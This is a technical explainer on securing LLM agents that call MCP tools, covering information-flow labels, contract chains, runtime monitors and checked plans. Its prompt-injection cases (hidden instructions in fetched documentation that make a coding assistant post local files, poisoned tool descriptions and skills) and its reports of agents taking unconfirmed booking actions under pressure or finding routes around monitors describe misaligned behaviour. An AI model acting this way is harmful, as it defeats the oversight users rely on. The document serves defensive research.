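In a simplified version of his example, two modules receive secret inputs and send each other private messages, including random filler. At a signal, each module publishes whether the total number of secret items it has sent and received is odd or even. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the secret inputs. Whatever they were, the module might have sent one more or one fewer filler message, so its total could be odd or even.

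When the modules are connected, each receives everything the other sends. If they exchange m messages and the first module also receives n secret inputs from elsewhere, the first module's total is m + n and the second's is m. Their published answers agree exactly when n is even, so an outsider who compares them learns whether the number of secret inputs was odd or even, although each module passed its check. The filler no longer hides this because both modules count it.

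McCullough proposed a stricter property, *restrictiveness*, which does hold when modules are connected. John McLean's more general 1994 analysis covered a family of such security properties. They generally still hold when systems run side by side or when one feeds the next, but not when outputs flow back to an earlier component. An agent has this kind of feedback, since each tool's result goes back to the model and influences its next call.

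In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider distinguished properties of single runs from requirements on whole sets of runs, which they called *hyperproperties*. Each run of a system either has or lacks an ordinary property, so one run in which a private file lands in a supplier's folder is enough to refute P. Noninterference is a hyperproperty that compares runs, so no single run can refute it. The assume-guarantee rule above deals with properties of single runs, and proofs that use it don't automatically combine into a proof of noninterference.

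For agent tools, *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* calls proving that security still holds when components are combined an open theoretical challenge. That is fair for security in general, but a policy about who may receive what has an older and more practical answer.

### Labels that each team can check alone

Information-flow labels replace the comparison between runs with a condition on each run. Let R(d) be the label on a piece of data d, the set of people who may receive it. The shared interface then needs three rules:

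- For every operation, R(result) ⊆ R(x) for each piece of data x on which the result depends.
- `send(d, p)` is allowed only if p ∈ R(d).
- `transfer(d, f)` is allowed only if everyone who can open f is in R(d).

The organisation starts by giving every private file a label that contains only staff. The first rule ensures that anything a module computes from a private file also has only staff in its label, and the other two ensure that only staff receive it. The argument is an induction over calls, because if all the labels are right before a call, they are right after it. Every rule concerns one call, so each team can check its own code against the rules, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the calls or on whether data flows in a loop. Labels would also stop the leak in McCullough's example. Both published answers depend on private messages, so they would get private labels and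 the rules would forbid the modules to publish them.

"Depends on" has to include influence through decisions. Suppose the agent sends a supplier the word "hello" only if a private file mentions a takeover. The message contains no private text, but its arrival reveals that the file mentions a takeover. The label on a call must therefore cover the data that led to the call. When a language model decides which calls to make, the cautious assumption is that everything it has read may have influenced everything it writes.

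Labels are stricter than noninterference, so they raise false alarms. If a program reads a private file, ignores it and returns the number 7, noninterference holds, but a simple labelling scheme may still mark the 7 as private. An organisation that wants to tell a supplier a delivery date from a private schedule needs a way to release that one fact, with someone answerable for the decision. The rules also do not cover leaks through timing, such as how long the agent takes to reply.

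### CONTINUITY

Mail receives plain text, so a label attached to a salary file is gone by the time `send` runs. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) study how facts that matter for security disappear or change between two components. They point out that if an earlier component drops a field that a decision depends on, the later component can't distinguish a good request from a bad one. Given two messages with the same text, one private and one public, Mail has to refuse both or risk sending the private one.

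A system published in September 2026 gives each component a contract with four parts, (A, G, P, M). A states what the component assumes about its input, and G states what it guarantees about its output. P lists the fields it must leave unchanged, and M lists the changes it may make to other fields, with a test that each change must pass.

M deals with a problem that signatures alone can't solve. Suppose a policy check approves a payment to "merchant 9", and the next component looks up the merchant's account number. If an attacker controls that component, it can substitute another account and sign the result. The signature would be genuine, and a permit issued afterwards would match the wrong account. CONTINUITY requires a separate signed statement from a trusted directory of which account belongs to merchant 9, and its verifier checks the component's result against that statement. In the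 running example, a component could make a similar substitution when it turns the folder name "Team reports" into the drive's internal identifier.

Each component signs a receipt that links its input to its output. A verifier checks the whole chain and issues a permit that works once, for one exact action. The code that carries out the action, which Zheng and Yang call the *finality sink*, checks the permit again immediately beforehand, including whether anyone has since revoked the authority behind it. They prove that no action in the protected classes can occur without a valid chain if seven conditions hold:

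- the request starts from an authenticated grant of authority
- earlier guarantees satisfy each component's assumptions
- every changed field passes its test
- no component adds authority or quietly lowers the protection on data, and untrusted data reaches a protected field only with a specific release
- the permit and the action match exactly
- the sink checks the current state just before acting
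- no route to the same effect bypasses the sink

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. An agent that can also run commands on the user's machine may be able to send mail without calling `send`. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in one domain where monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

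The proof also depends on a *trusted computing base*, the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Here it includes the verifier, the sinks, the keys, the records of used and revoked permits, and every directory or other authority whose statements the verifier accepts. The language model is outside it, and the proof covers any request the model might make. Zheng and Yang tested the prototype's core, which is 1,523 lines of Python, but did not prove it correct.

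The reported median times are 4.21 milliseconds to verify a chain and 7.17 milliseconds for the full process, excluding network delays and permanent storage. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* puts a typical model response at 0.5 to 5 seconds, so users would hardly notice the added delay. The records grow from about 8 KiB for one step to 49 KiB for twenty.

The security results need more caution. CONTINUITY stopped all 2,560 simulated attacks and completed all 700 legitimate tasks, while the best of the incomplete designs let 65.6% of the attacks through. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, built the attacks from 128 combinations of 32 kinds of fault and four settings. The incomplete design missed 84 of these combinations, or 65.6%, so the percentage measures the share that the design doesn't cover and can't predict how often an attacker would succeed.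 The tests didn't use a language model. Zheng and Yang say that the results don't estimate real-world risk, and that the system would enforce a wrong statement from a trusted directory.

CONTINUITY tracks only selected fields and doesn't prevent leaks through permitted text, so it isn't a complete system of information-flow labels. It also doesn't work with MCP yet. An organisation that wanted these checks would have to build the connection itself and put a sink in front of Mail and every storage service.

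### Machine-written proofs across several functions

Language models are much worse at writing these contracts and proofs for functions that depend on one another than for single functions. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 400 Dafny programs of two to five functions each. Models had produced verified results more than 58% of the time on earlier single-function benchmarks, but the best model succeeded on only 2% of the 300 programs in which each function feeds the next, even with eight attempts at each.

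In a 2025 preprint, Xu, Li and colleagues took programs that Dafny had already verified, removed the contracts and asked models to write them again. The most common failure, at 39.2%, was a fragile specification. A postcondition that is slightly too weak doesn't establish the next function's precondition, and the problem spreads down the chain even though each contract looks reasonable on its own. The preprint reported 7% for the best model, on an earlier version of the benchmark. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, and later systems do much better on related tasks.

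The improvement is clearest when models start from finished specifications. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests proofs about systems written in Rust, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 tasks. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 43 projects of several modules each. It provides fixed interfaces and 2,705 specifications, which language models drafted and people reviewed, and agents must write both the code and the proofs. The best agent fully completed 27 projects, and no agent completed 10 of the others. In those 10, the failures were concentrated in specifications that span modules, where agents tried to prove each statement separately instead of building the shared lemmas they needed.

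How people organise the agents also seems to matter. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports that CoCo-Prover solved up to 26 of the same 43 projects, while ordinary coding agents solved at most three. The latter result is hard to reconcile with the 27 that Ye and colleagues' best agent solved. Different models and spending limits probably explain much of the gap, so neither number reliably indicates what a team should expect.

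*VERDICT* writes contracts that fit together, which is closer to what tool teams need. It assigns an agent to every function, and each agent first guesses the contracts of the functions that its own function calls. When a guess is wrong, the agent can request a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition from the called function, or strengthen its own function's precondition, which its callers must then satisfy. These requests travel along the chain of calls until the contracts agree. This method ruled out nearly all potential runtime errors, such as invalid memory access, in a 20,000-line program that reads security certificates, and it took hours where experts had previously needed months.

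Agent tools would be a harder case. When *VERDICT*'s agents guess a contract, they read the code of the functions they call, which modular checking rules out. They can also change any contract in the program, but if the LocalFiles team needs a stronger guarantee from `create`, it has to persuade the owners of core to change the interface. Every storage team then has to check its code again.

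## When a language model makes the calls

Each proof about a single module assumed that the caller would meet the module's preconditions. Combining the proofs also required assuming that modules affect one another only through the calls and data their interfaces declare. A verifier can confirm both assumptions when the caller is ordinary code, but neither is safe when a language model calls the tools.

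### A caller that nobody can verify

When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier checks the calling code and requires a proof that the precondition is true at that point. When a language model makes the call, there is no such code to check, because the model's choices come from billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. No known check of the weights can establish that the model will never address a private message to an outsider.

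Developers usually put the rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. With cooperative customers, an agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule in all 50 tasks. Sikaroudi then had the customers object the first time the agent asked for confirmation and tell it to get on with the job, without saying yes. Haiku made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and the older gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50.

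A tester who tried only cooperative customers would have concluded that the model obeys the rule. The problem didn't show in the benchmark's scores either. In the first round of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with unconfirmed changes got full marks because the final bookings were as expected.

Servers can catch some bad calls themselves. LocalFiles can check whether a source file exists and return an error if it doesn't. But Mail can't determine whether a message contains private text, or whether the agent looked in the sent folder before repeating a call, because both depend on events outside Mail. Other ordinary code has to check these conditions before the call reaches Mail.

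A *runtime monitor* is code of this kind. It examines each proposed call before it runs and blocks those that break a contract or policy. Let A be the assumption that every call reaching Mail meets Mail's precondition. Nobody can prove ⟨true, model, A⟩, but a team can prove

⟨true, model ‖ monitor, A⟩

for any model at all, because no call reaches Mail unless the monitor has passed it. The proof only has to examine the monitor. It does require that the monitor can see everything the precondition mentions and that the agent has no other route to Mail.

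### Text from one module can change how another is used

According to *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), the host collects the names, parameters and descriptions of every server's tools into one list. It sends this list to the model with the system prompt, the user's request and the conversation history, which includes the results of earlier calls. Because the model receives all the tool descriptions together, it may act on a sentence in a weather tool's description when it writes a message with `send`.

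The weather server and Mail don't refer to each other, so neither statically depends upon the other by Millstein and colleagues' definition. Adding the weather server therefore leaves the proof about Mail's code valid, but the text it adds can change which calls Mail receives. This can happen without an attacker. For example, if CloudDrive's description calls it the best tool for all documents, the model may start uploading files that it would otherwise have copied locally.

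Deliberate attacks, like the theft through a fetched web page and a file converter, are more serious. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026) describes several others that the security company Noma collected. In one, a coding assistant fetched documentation containing hidden instructions and posted local files where the attacker could read them, while the user saw only ordinary coding help. In another, the instructions were in a customer record that came from a public web form.

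Noma also points to *skills*, files of written instructions that an agent loads into its context. A skill can influence the agent without making any calls. A log may show that a skill loaded and that the agent later deleted a file, but a reader can only guess whether the skill led to the deletion.

It is hard to say how common such text is. OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, meaning instructions aimed at the model. The figure for agent skills was 26%. The magazine doesn't say how many servers OX flagged, and the total also includes JavaScript packages, Python packages and skills, so nobody can work out from these figures what share of all MCP servers contains such text. OX also sells a security platform to software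 developers, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

Two other scans started from all the servers they covered. *your ai can be given secret instructions in plain english*, by Island, also a vendor, reports that about 3.3% of server builds showed some sign of manipulation, although this includes output designed to mislead the person reading it. Northecho, a little-known blog, reports a scan of 1,139 servers that flagged seven for text in their descriptions or parameters. A manual review found that all seven were false alarms, including security tools that listed typical attack phrases in order to detect them.

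These scans examine the servers, so they can't count instructions in a web page or email that a non-malicious server passes on. An organisation whose agent reads outside content should expect to encounter such instructions eventually, however few servers are malicious.

Model developers train their models to ignore such instructions, which helps but doesn't guarantee that they will. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test in which a server asked for a harmless file and the user gave it permanent permission to read files. The server then asked for a sensitive file and received it without the user being asked again. According to OX, Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour, and that a model's detection of malicious content is a best-effort measure and not a security boundary.

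The alternatives don't require anyone to trust the model. They differ in what they guarantee:

| Response | What is guaranteed whatever the model writes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor every call | no call that breaks a written rule runs | the agent may get stuck |
| Offer only legal operations | the model can't use an operation out of turn | the limits apply to whole operations |
| Check a plan or program first | no rejected program runs, not even in part | extra model calls and retries |
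| Track labels through the model | private content reaches only people its label allows | many harmless calls are blocked |

### Monitoring every call

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework with a runtime monitor, SpecMonitor, that enforces a contract for each tool and policy rules about the sequence of calls. The rules are logical formulas over a *trace*, the record of every call so far with its arguments and result.

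Mail's rule about repeated messages would be written like this:

∀ c₁, c₂ : send. [c₁ ≺ c₂ ∧ same(c₁, c₂) ∧ c₁.r = OutcomeUnknown] ⇒ ∃ d : check_sent. [c₁ ≺ d ≺ c₂ ∧ about(d, c₁) ∧ d.r = absent]

Here c₁ ≺ c₂ means that c₁ came before c₂, and c₁.r is the result of c₁. In words, if the agent tries to send a message and doesn't know whether it was sent, it may try again only after checking the sent folder and finding that the message isn't there.

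Suppose `send` returns `OutcomeUnknown` and the model immediately tries again. SpecMonitor adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace, finds no check of the sent folder, blocks the call and gives the model the reason. The model can then check the folder and, if the message isn't there, send it again. This adds very little time because SpecMonitor only searches the trace and needs no theorem prover. After a call runs, SpecMonitor also compares the result with the tool's postcondition. If the result violates the postcondition, the agent stops, because the contract is wrong and the other checks relied on it.

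Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, turn such rules into small state machines. Their system, ContrAgent, would need to remember the uncertain message and one of two states:

```
state     event                                  next state
clear     send returns OutcomeUnknown            unknown
unknown   the same send again                    (blocked)
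unknown   sent folder lacks the message          clear
unknown   anything else                          unknown
```

The rules in ContrAgent are *temporal contracts*, which are assume-guarantee contracts with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A contract might guarantee that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation. Separating the assumption from the guarantee lets an organisation see whether the agent or its surroundings caused a failure. ContrAgent also checks whether the contracts conflict.

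Blocking works for some rules and not others. Take the rule that an agent must eventually read back every file it writes:

always (write ⇒ eventually read)

Right after a write, the trace doesn't satisfy the rule, but the agent can still satisfy it by doing the read. ContrAgent blocks a call only when the call would make a violation permanent, so it allows the write. If the session ends without the read, ContrAgent can report the failure but can no longer prevent it. Blocking can enforce only safety properties, which are properties whose violations happen at a definite moment.

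Xiao and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Sponsio Labs, tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks. They report that it was competitive with language-model judges and other safeguards, and that its delay per call was orders of magnitude shorter. It also always gives the same verdict for the same trace, which a language-model judge may not.

### Offering only the legal operations

Sikaroudi's software library, also called Concordat, prevents many bad calls by limiting the model's options. A developer describes the agent as a set of states and declares which operations are legal in each one. On every turn, Concordat gives the model only the operations that are legal in the current state. If the model calls any other operation by name, it gets an error and nothing runs.

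For the airline, Sikaroudi used two states, *chatting* and *confirmed*. The model can look things up in either state, but the operations that change bookings are visible to it only in *confirmed*. The agent enters that state when the customer's message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah", and any other message returns it to *chatting*.

Before the agent runs, Concordat checks that the agent can reach every state and, from each one, a permitted ending. It also checks agents that another team has extended. In one example, a refund agent must verify the customer's identity, propose an amount and get a person's approval. Another team adds an instant refund that skips these steps. Concordat rejects the extended agent and lists the skipped steps.

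With Concordat, neither model made an unconfirmed change under pressure. But as Sikaroudi points out, this result was certain in advance, because the gate and the measurement use the same test for a "yes". That test would accept "yes, but not that one". The more informative findings are how often the standard agent broke the rule, which Sikaroudi confirmed by reading 49 of the flagged changes, and how little the restriction seems to have affected how many runs passed. Haiku passed 105 of 128 runs with Concordat and 112 without, while gpt-4.1 passed 22 of 50 with it and 20 without. Neither difference is statistically significant.

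The restriction did cause some failures. Haiku failed 13 runs with Concordat that it passed without it, and in 11 of them it gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then added instructions telling the model to restate the change and ask again, and gpt-4.1 transferred fewer customers with Concordat than without it. The model also changed from Haiku to gpt-4.1, so the instructions may not have caused the improvement. Disappearing tools can also confuse a model. In an early run, a model doubted a correct result because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list.

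For Mail, hiding operations would block too much. After a broken connection, the contract forbids only resending the same message, but Concordat would have to hide `send` altogether, which would also block messages to everyone else. The label rule has the same problem, because whether `send` is legal depends on the message and the recipient. An organisation could hide operations that are never legal in a given state and use a monitor for rules about arguments.

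### Checking a plan before it runs

A monitor checks one call at a time, so it may let an agent start a job that the agent can't finish without breaking the rules. SOTERIA therefore has the model write a plan, which Dafny checks before the agent calls any tool.

A plan consists of states, calls and conditions for moving from one state to the next. Here is a simplified plan for copying a report to the drive and telling a colleague about it:

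```
COPY       r = transfer(report, folder)     go to CHECK
CHECK      if r = ok                        go to TELL
           if r = NameTaken                 go to ASK
TELL       send(notice, colleague)          go to DONE
ASK        stop and ask the user for another name
```

Let Σ(s) be everything the verifier knows when the plan reaches state s, based on the contracts of the tools called so far. If the plan calls tool *a* with arguments *v* under condition *g*, the verifier has to prove

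Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

which means that the call will meet the tool's precondition Pₐ. To make sure that the plan can't get stuck, it must also prove

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

where g₁ to gₙ are the conditions for leaving the state. The plan above fails this test at CHECK. According to the contract, `transfer` may also return `NoSpace` or `Unavailable`, and the plan has no branch for either. The verifier reports the error, and the model can add the missing branches before it copies anything. This check is one reason for declaring failures precisely.

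Dafny also checks that every path through the plan follows the policy rules, including rules that a monitor can't enforce by blocking calls, such as a requirement to read a file back after writing it. The whole check is modular and treats standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking, as sub-plans with their own contracts.

If the planner doesn't produce a fully verified plan within eight retries, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified one. Even with a good plan, the model that carries it out may depart from it, so SpecMonitor still checks every call. When SpecMonitor blocks a call, the plan shows the model which steps remain.

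### SOTERIA's results

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline, 114 from an online shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files and documents. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, they ran each model without safeguards and with three other guard systems.

None of the four models broke a rule in any task with SOTERIA, so conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, was 100%. No comparison system exceeded 93%. Task success was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher with SOTERIA than with the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark, and 1.7 times as high on average. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 90.4% of the shop tasks with SOTERIA and in 46.5% without safeguards, the best alternative in that case.

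A task counts as a success here only if the agent finishes it without breaking a rule, so part of the gain comes from the scoring. Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks without safeguards and 18.6% with SOTERIA. But without safeguards it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it finished, which left a success rate of 11.6%, lower than SOTERIA's. The gain in the shop tasks is more convincing, because the agent without safeguards finished only 53.5% of them, even counting those in which it broke a rule.

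Nearly all of the conformance comes from SpecMonitor. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan, 12 with verified plans and sub-plans, and none when SpecMonitor was added to those. The success rate across these three setups rose from 44% to 50% to 60%.

The main results come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries. SOTERIA succeeded on an average of 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec, another monitor, on 48.0%, but their confidence intervals overlapped. Conformance stayed at 100%. Planning also costs money. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 with SOTERIA and $0.32 without safeguards.

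The researchers measured violations with the same rules that SpecMonitor enforces, so if SpecMonitor works correctly, it blocks every call that would count as a violation. The perfect conformance score is therefore good evidence that the software enforces its rules, but it can't show whether any rules are missing or wrong.

A language model drafted the rules, and people then compared them with each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. Even so, He et al. report that they corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. An organisation that starts using such a monitor should expect to do the same, but it may discover mistakes in the rules only after the agent has acted on them.

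### Programs in a language that tracks capabilities

Some agents write short programs that combine several tool calls. The compiler can then check the whole program before any of it runs, much as it would check code written by a person.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes code in a restricted form of Scala 3. An experimental Scala 3 feature called *capture checking* records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. A function of type `String -> Int` takes text, returns a number and can't use any capabilities. The type of a function that can send mail must list that capability, as in `String ->{mail} Unit`. Functions without capabilities are *pure*, meaning they compute a result and have no effects.

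The framework puts private content in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can process what is inside only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method:

```
val salaries = readClassified("salaries.txt")

salaries.map(s => s.length)            // accepted
salaries.map(s => send(s, supplier))   // rejected by the compiler
```

The accepted line returns the length of the file in a new `Classified` wrapper. The compiler rejects the other line because its function uses the mail capability. The restricted language also forbids the features that programmers normally use to bypass type checks, so the agent can't use them to unwrap the file.

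The agent can still get a summary of the file by sending the wrapped text to a separate, trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary. If the agent prints that summary, it receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the actual text on a separate channel. The private content never enters the agent's context.

Odersky and colleagues tested this with an untrusted model running the agent and a project folder that contained secret keys and documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected instructions and added 11 direct or deceptive requests for secrets, for a total of 131 trials. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M2.5. Without it, Sonnet kept the secrets in 98.5% of the trials and MiniMax in 91.6%. MiniMax was much weaker against the 11 malicious requests, eight of which succeeded. On a general benchmark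 of injected instructions, the framework stopped all but one.

Writing Scala didn't seem to hinder the agents much. On τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. On a set of software repairs, MiniMax scored slightly lower with Scala, at 41.7% against 43.3%.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that lets a program leave a gap for the model to fill when execution reaches it. The surrounding program specifies the type of result required, and the compiler accepts or rejects the model's code as a whole. In one example, the model must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number. Its code does the subtraction but returns a sentence. In a language without such a check, the balance would already have changed when the error appeared.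 Here the compiler rejects the code before it runs, so the balance is still 100 and the model can safely try again.

Zhao and colleagues report that the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated programs on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions. The agent solved 76.0% of 392 tasks on τ²-bench, about as many as an ordinary agent did. An accepted program can still fail halfway, for example if the network goes down after its first call, so each tool has to leave things in the state its contract specifies.

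Both systems limit what the model can do once untrusted text has influenced it, but neither tries to prevent that influence. An instruction in a web page may lead the model to write code that mails out the salary file, but that code won't compile. This protection doesn't cover information that leaks through timing, or commands that the agent runs outside Scala. Types of this kind also don't express most preconditions or rules about order. The compiler would accept a program that sends the same message twice, so the compiler can't replace a monitor.

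### Tracking labels through the model

The rules for information-flow labels are manageable for ordinary code, because a programmer or compiler can trace which inputs affect which outputs. Nobody can do this for a language model, so its output has to carry the restrictions of everything in its context. If the context contains items x₁ to xₙ, anything the model writes may go only to people who may receive all of them:

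R(output) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

The host can keep this label alongside the conversation and attach it to every call. This solves Mail's problem with plain text, because a monitor can compare the label on the message with the recipient. If the agent has read the salary file, the label includes only staff, and the monitor blocks any message to a supplier, whether the model copied the salaries, paraphrased them or let them affect its wording.

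The monitor also blocks harmless calls. Suppose the agent reads the salary file in the morning, and a supplier asks for the office's opening hours in the afternoon. The opening hours are public, but the monitor blocks the reply because the salary file is still in the context. The label can only become stricter during a conversation, so in a long one the agent may eventually be unable to write to anyone outside.

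Labels can also record how far the agent should trust its data. Once the model has read a web page, anything it writes is no more trustworthy than that page. An organisation could require trusted input for `send`, so that the agent would need a person's approval to send mail after reading outside content. Unlike the other responses, this one directly restricts the influence of tool text. But tool descriptions are in the context from the start, so if one comes from an untrusted server, nothing the model writes is trusted. Someone therefore has to review and approve the descriptions, and the client has to make sure they don't change afterwards.

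The usual way to keep the label loose is to exclude private or untrusted content from the main model's context. One model plans the work and makes the calls but handles such content only by reference, while another reads it and has no tools. The `Classified` wrapper and the trusted model follow this pattern. Xiao and colleagues list four other systems that track data or privileges as an agent works: Progent, CaMeL, RTBAS and Fides. Odersky and colleagues argue that systems like CaMeL lose track of a value once it enters the model's conversation as ordinary language. Their own design avoids this because the agent never sees the text.

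An agent that can't see the text also can't base its actions on it. Suppose a user asks the agent to alert the legal department if a private file mentions a takeover. A pure function can look for the word, but it returns the answer in a `Classified` wrapper, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to call `send`. The organisation would have to provide a special operation that releases this yes-or-no answer to the legal department. Any other task whose next step depends on private content would need a similar operation. A trusted model that reads the files can also misread them, which is a risk of using models inside tools.

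### A wrong call that passes every check

One of SOTERIA's airline rules shows how a call can satisfy every formula and still break the policy. The airline compensates customers with $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 per passenger for a delayed one. The printed formula for the amount is

amount = 100 · n ∨ amount = 50 · n

where n is the number of passengers. Nothing in it connects the amount to what happened to the flight.

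Suppose a gold member with three passengers on the booking complains about a delay. The agent looks up the customer, the reservation and the flight, and the flight's status is "delayed". It then proposes a certificate for $300. These are the rules that apply:

| What the rule requires | What the trace shows |
|---|---|
| the agent has looked up the customer, and a reservation or flight | it has looked up all three |
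| the flight number comes from a reservation the agent looked up | it does |
| the customer is a silver or gold member, has insurance or flies business class | gold member |
| the amount is $100 or $50 per passenger | 300 = 100 × 3 |
| a status check returned "cancelled" or "delayed" | "delayed" |

The correct amount was $150, but the call satisfies all five, so a monitor that follows the printed rules lets it through. Checking the plan wouldn't help, because the verifier would use the same formula. Concordat would offer the operation as soon as the customer said yes, and a customer who hears "$300" will probably say yes. A Scala compiler would accept the call, because the amount is a valid number and no private information goes to anyone who shouldn't have it. The benchmark would mark the task as failed if its expected amount was $150, but the conformance score would stay at 100%.

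This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it:

(status = cancelled ∧ amount = 100 · n) ∨ (status = delayed ∧ amount = 50 · n)

The status and passenger count should also come from the same reservation, or the agent could combine a delay on one reservation with the passenger count of another.

Some wrong calls would pass even a perfect set of policy rules. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a private budget to Ana, but the organisation employs two Anas and the agent picks the wrong one. She is a member of staff, so the label allows it, and Mail delivers the message unaltered to the address it received. No rule about staff and outsiders can catch this, because only the user knows which Ana was meant. The agent's software can ask the user to confirm the recipient's full name and address before it sends anything private. Ordinary code should handle this confirmation by displaying the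 call's actual arguments, since a summary by the model could repeat the mistake.

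## When a tool contains a learned component

The label rules assume that every private file has a label that lists only staff. Few organisations have labelled their old files, so the organisation in the running example adds a fifth module, Labeller. Its single operation, `classify`, passes a file's text to a classifier, a model trained on files people have sorted into private and public. The classifier is a *learned component* because its behaviour comes from training rather than written code. Unlike the language model that runs the agent, it makes no calls, but other modules rely on its answer.

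The contract that everyone would like is short:

```
classify(item)
  ensures   result is private if item is private, and public otherwise
```

Nobody can prove that a learned classifier correctly distinguishes private files from all others. A verifier would need a formula that is true of private files and false of all others, and an organisation that had such a formula could run it directly instead of using a classifier.

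A wrong label also spreads to every copy and summary of a file. If Labeller marks a salary file as public, `transfer` and `send` can pass its content to outsiders without breaking their contracts. The team therefore needs either a contract that Labeller can meet or a system that depends less on Labeller's answers.

### What a wrapper can guarantee

The easiest promise to keep concerns the form of the answer. Ordinary code around the classifier can enforce it:

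```
classify(item)
  answer = model(text of item), waiting at most two seconds
  if answer is exactly "public"    return public
  otherwise                        return private
```

A verifier can prove that this code always returns one of the two labels, and that a crash, a timeout or a garbled answer counts as "private". If Labeller also runs in a sandbox without network access, it can't send the files anywhere. But a model that answers "public" every time would satisfy this contract too.

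In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which covers vehicles and robots that contain large models, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a learned component's interface also be able to report "unknown". It would do so when an input falls outside the conditions its developers assumed, so that later components don't treat a guess as a fact. Labeller could return `unknown` for a language that its training files didn't include, and the other modules would treat the file as private. This only helps with inputs that Labeller can detect as unusual.

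### Proving that nearby inputs get the same answer

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula, so a verifier can prove some facts about it. The best-known one is *local robustness*. Let x₀ be an input that people have labelled private, written as a list of numbers, and let f_private and f_public be the network's scores for the two labels. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

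for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in every position i, f_private(x) > f_public(x)

In words, no change of at most ε to each number can turn the answer into "public". The best tools prove this with *bound propagation* and *branch and bound*, and a network with two inputs is enough to show how they work. Suppose it computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 0.2 − x₂)

m = h₁ − 2h₂

where m is the private score minus the public score. Take x₀ = (0.55, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, so x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Bound propagation carries these ranges through the formulas. It finds that h₁ is at least 0.15 and h₂ is at most 0.1, so m is at least 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05. That doesn't settle the question, because a negative m would mean "public".

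The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at x₂ = 0.3, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x₂ = 0.1. Branch and bound therefore splits the range at x₂ = 0.2. In the lower half, h₁ is at least 0.25 and h₂ is at most 0.1, so m is at least 0.05. In the upper half, h₂ is 0 and m is at least 0.15. Since m is positive in both halves, the network is robust at x₀. Real tools use tighter bounds than these ranges, but each split can double the number of cases, and a large network may have far too many to check.

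*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 186 questions about a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. It also settled all 150 questions about malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. For image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 160 of 200 local robustness questions, in a set that excluded the easiest ones. Other benchmarks asked whether a larger input always gives a larger output, or whether a prediction stays within a fixed error.

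The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some questions about it covered changes to only a single pixel. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, used image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters because its designers had cut the number of layers to keep verification feasible. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times larger than the largest of these classifiers.

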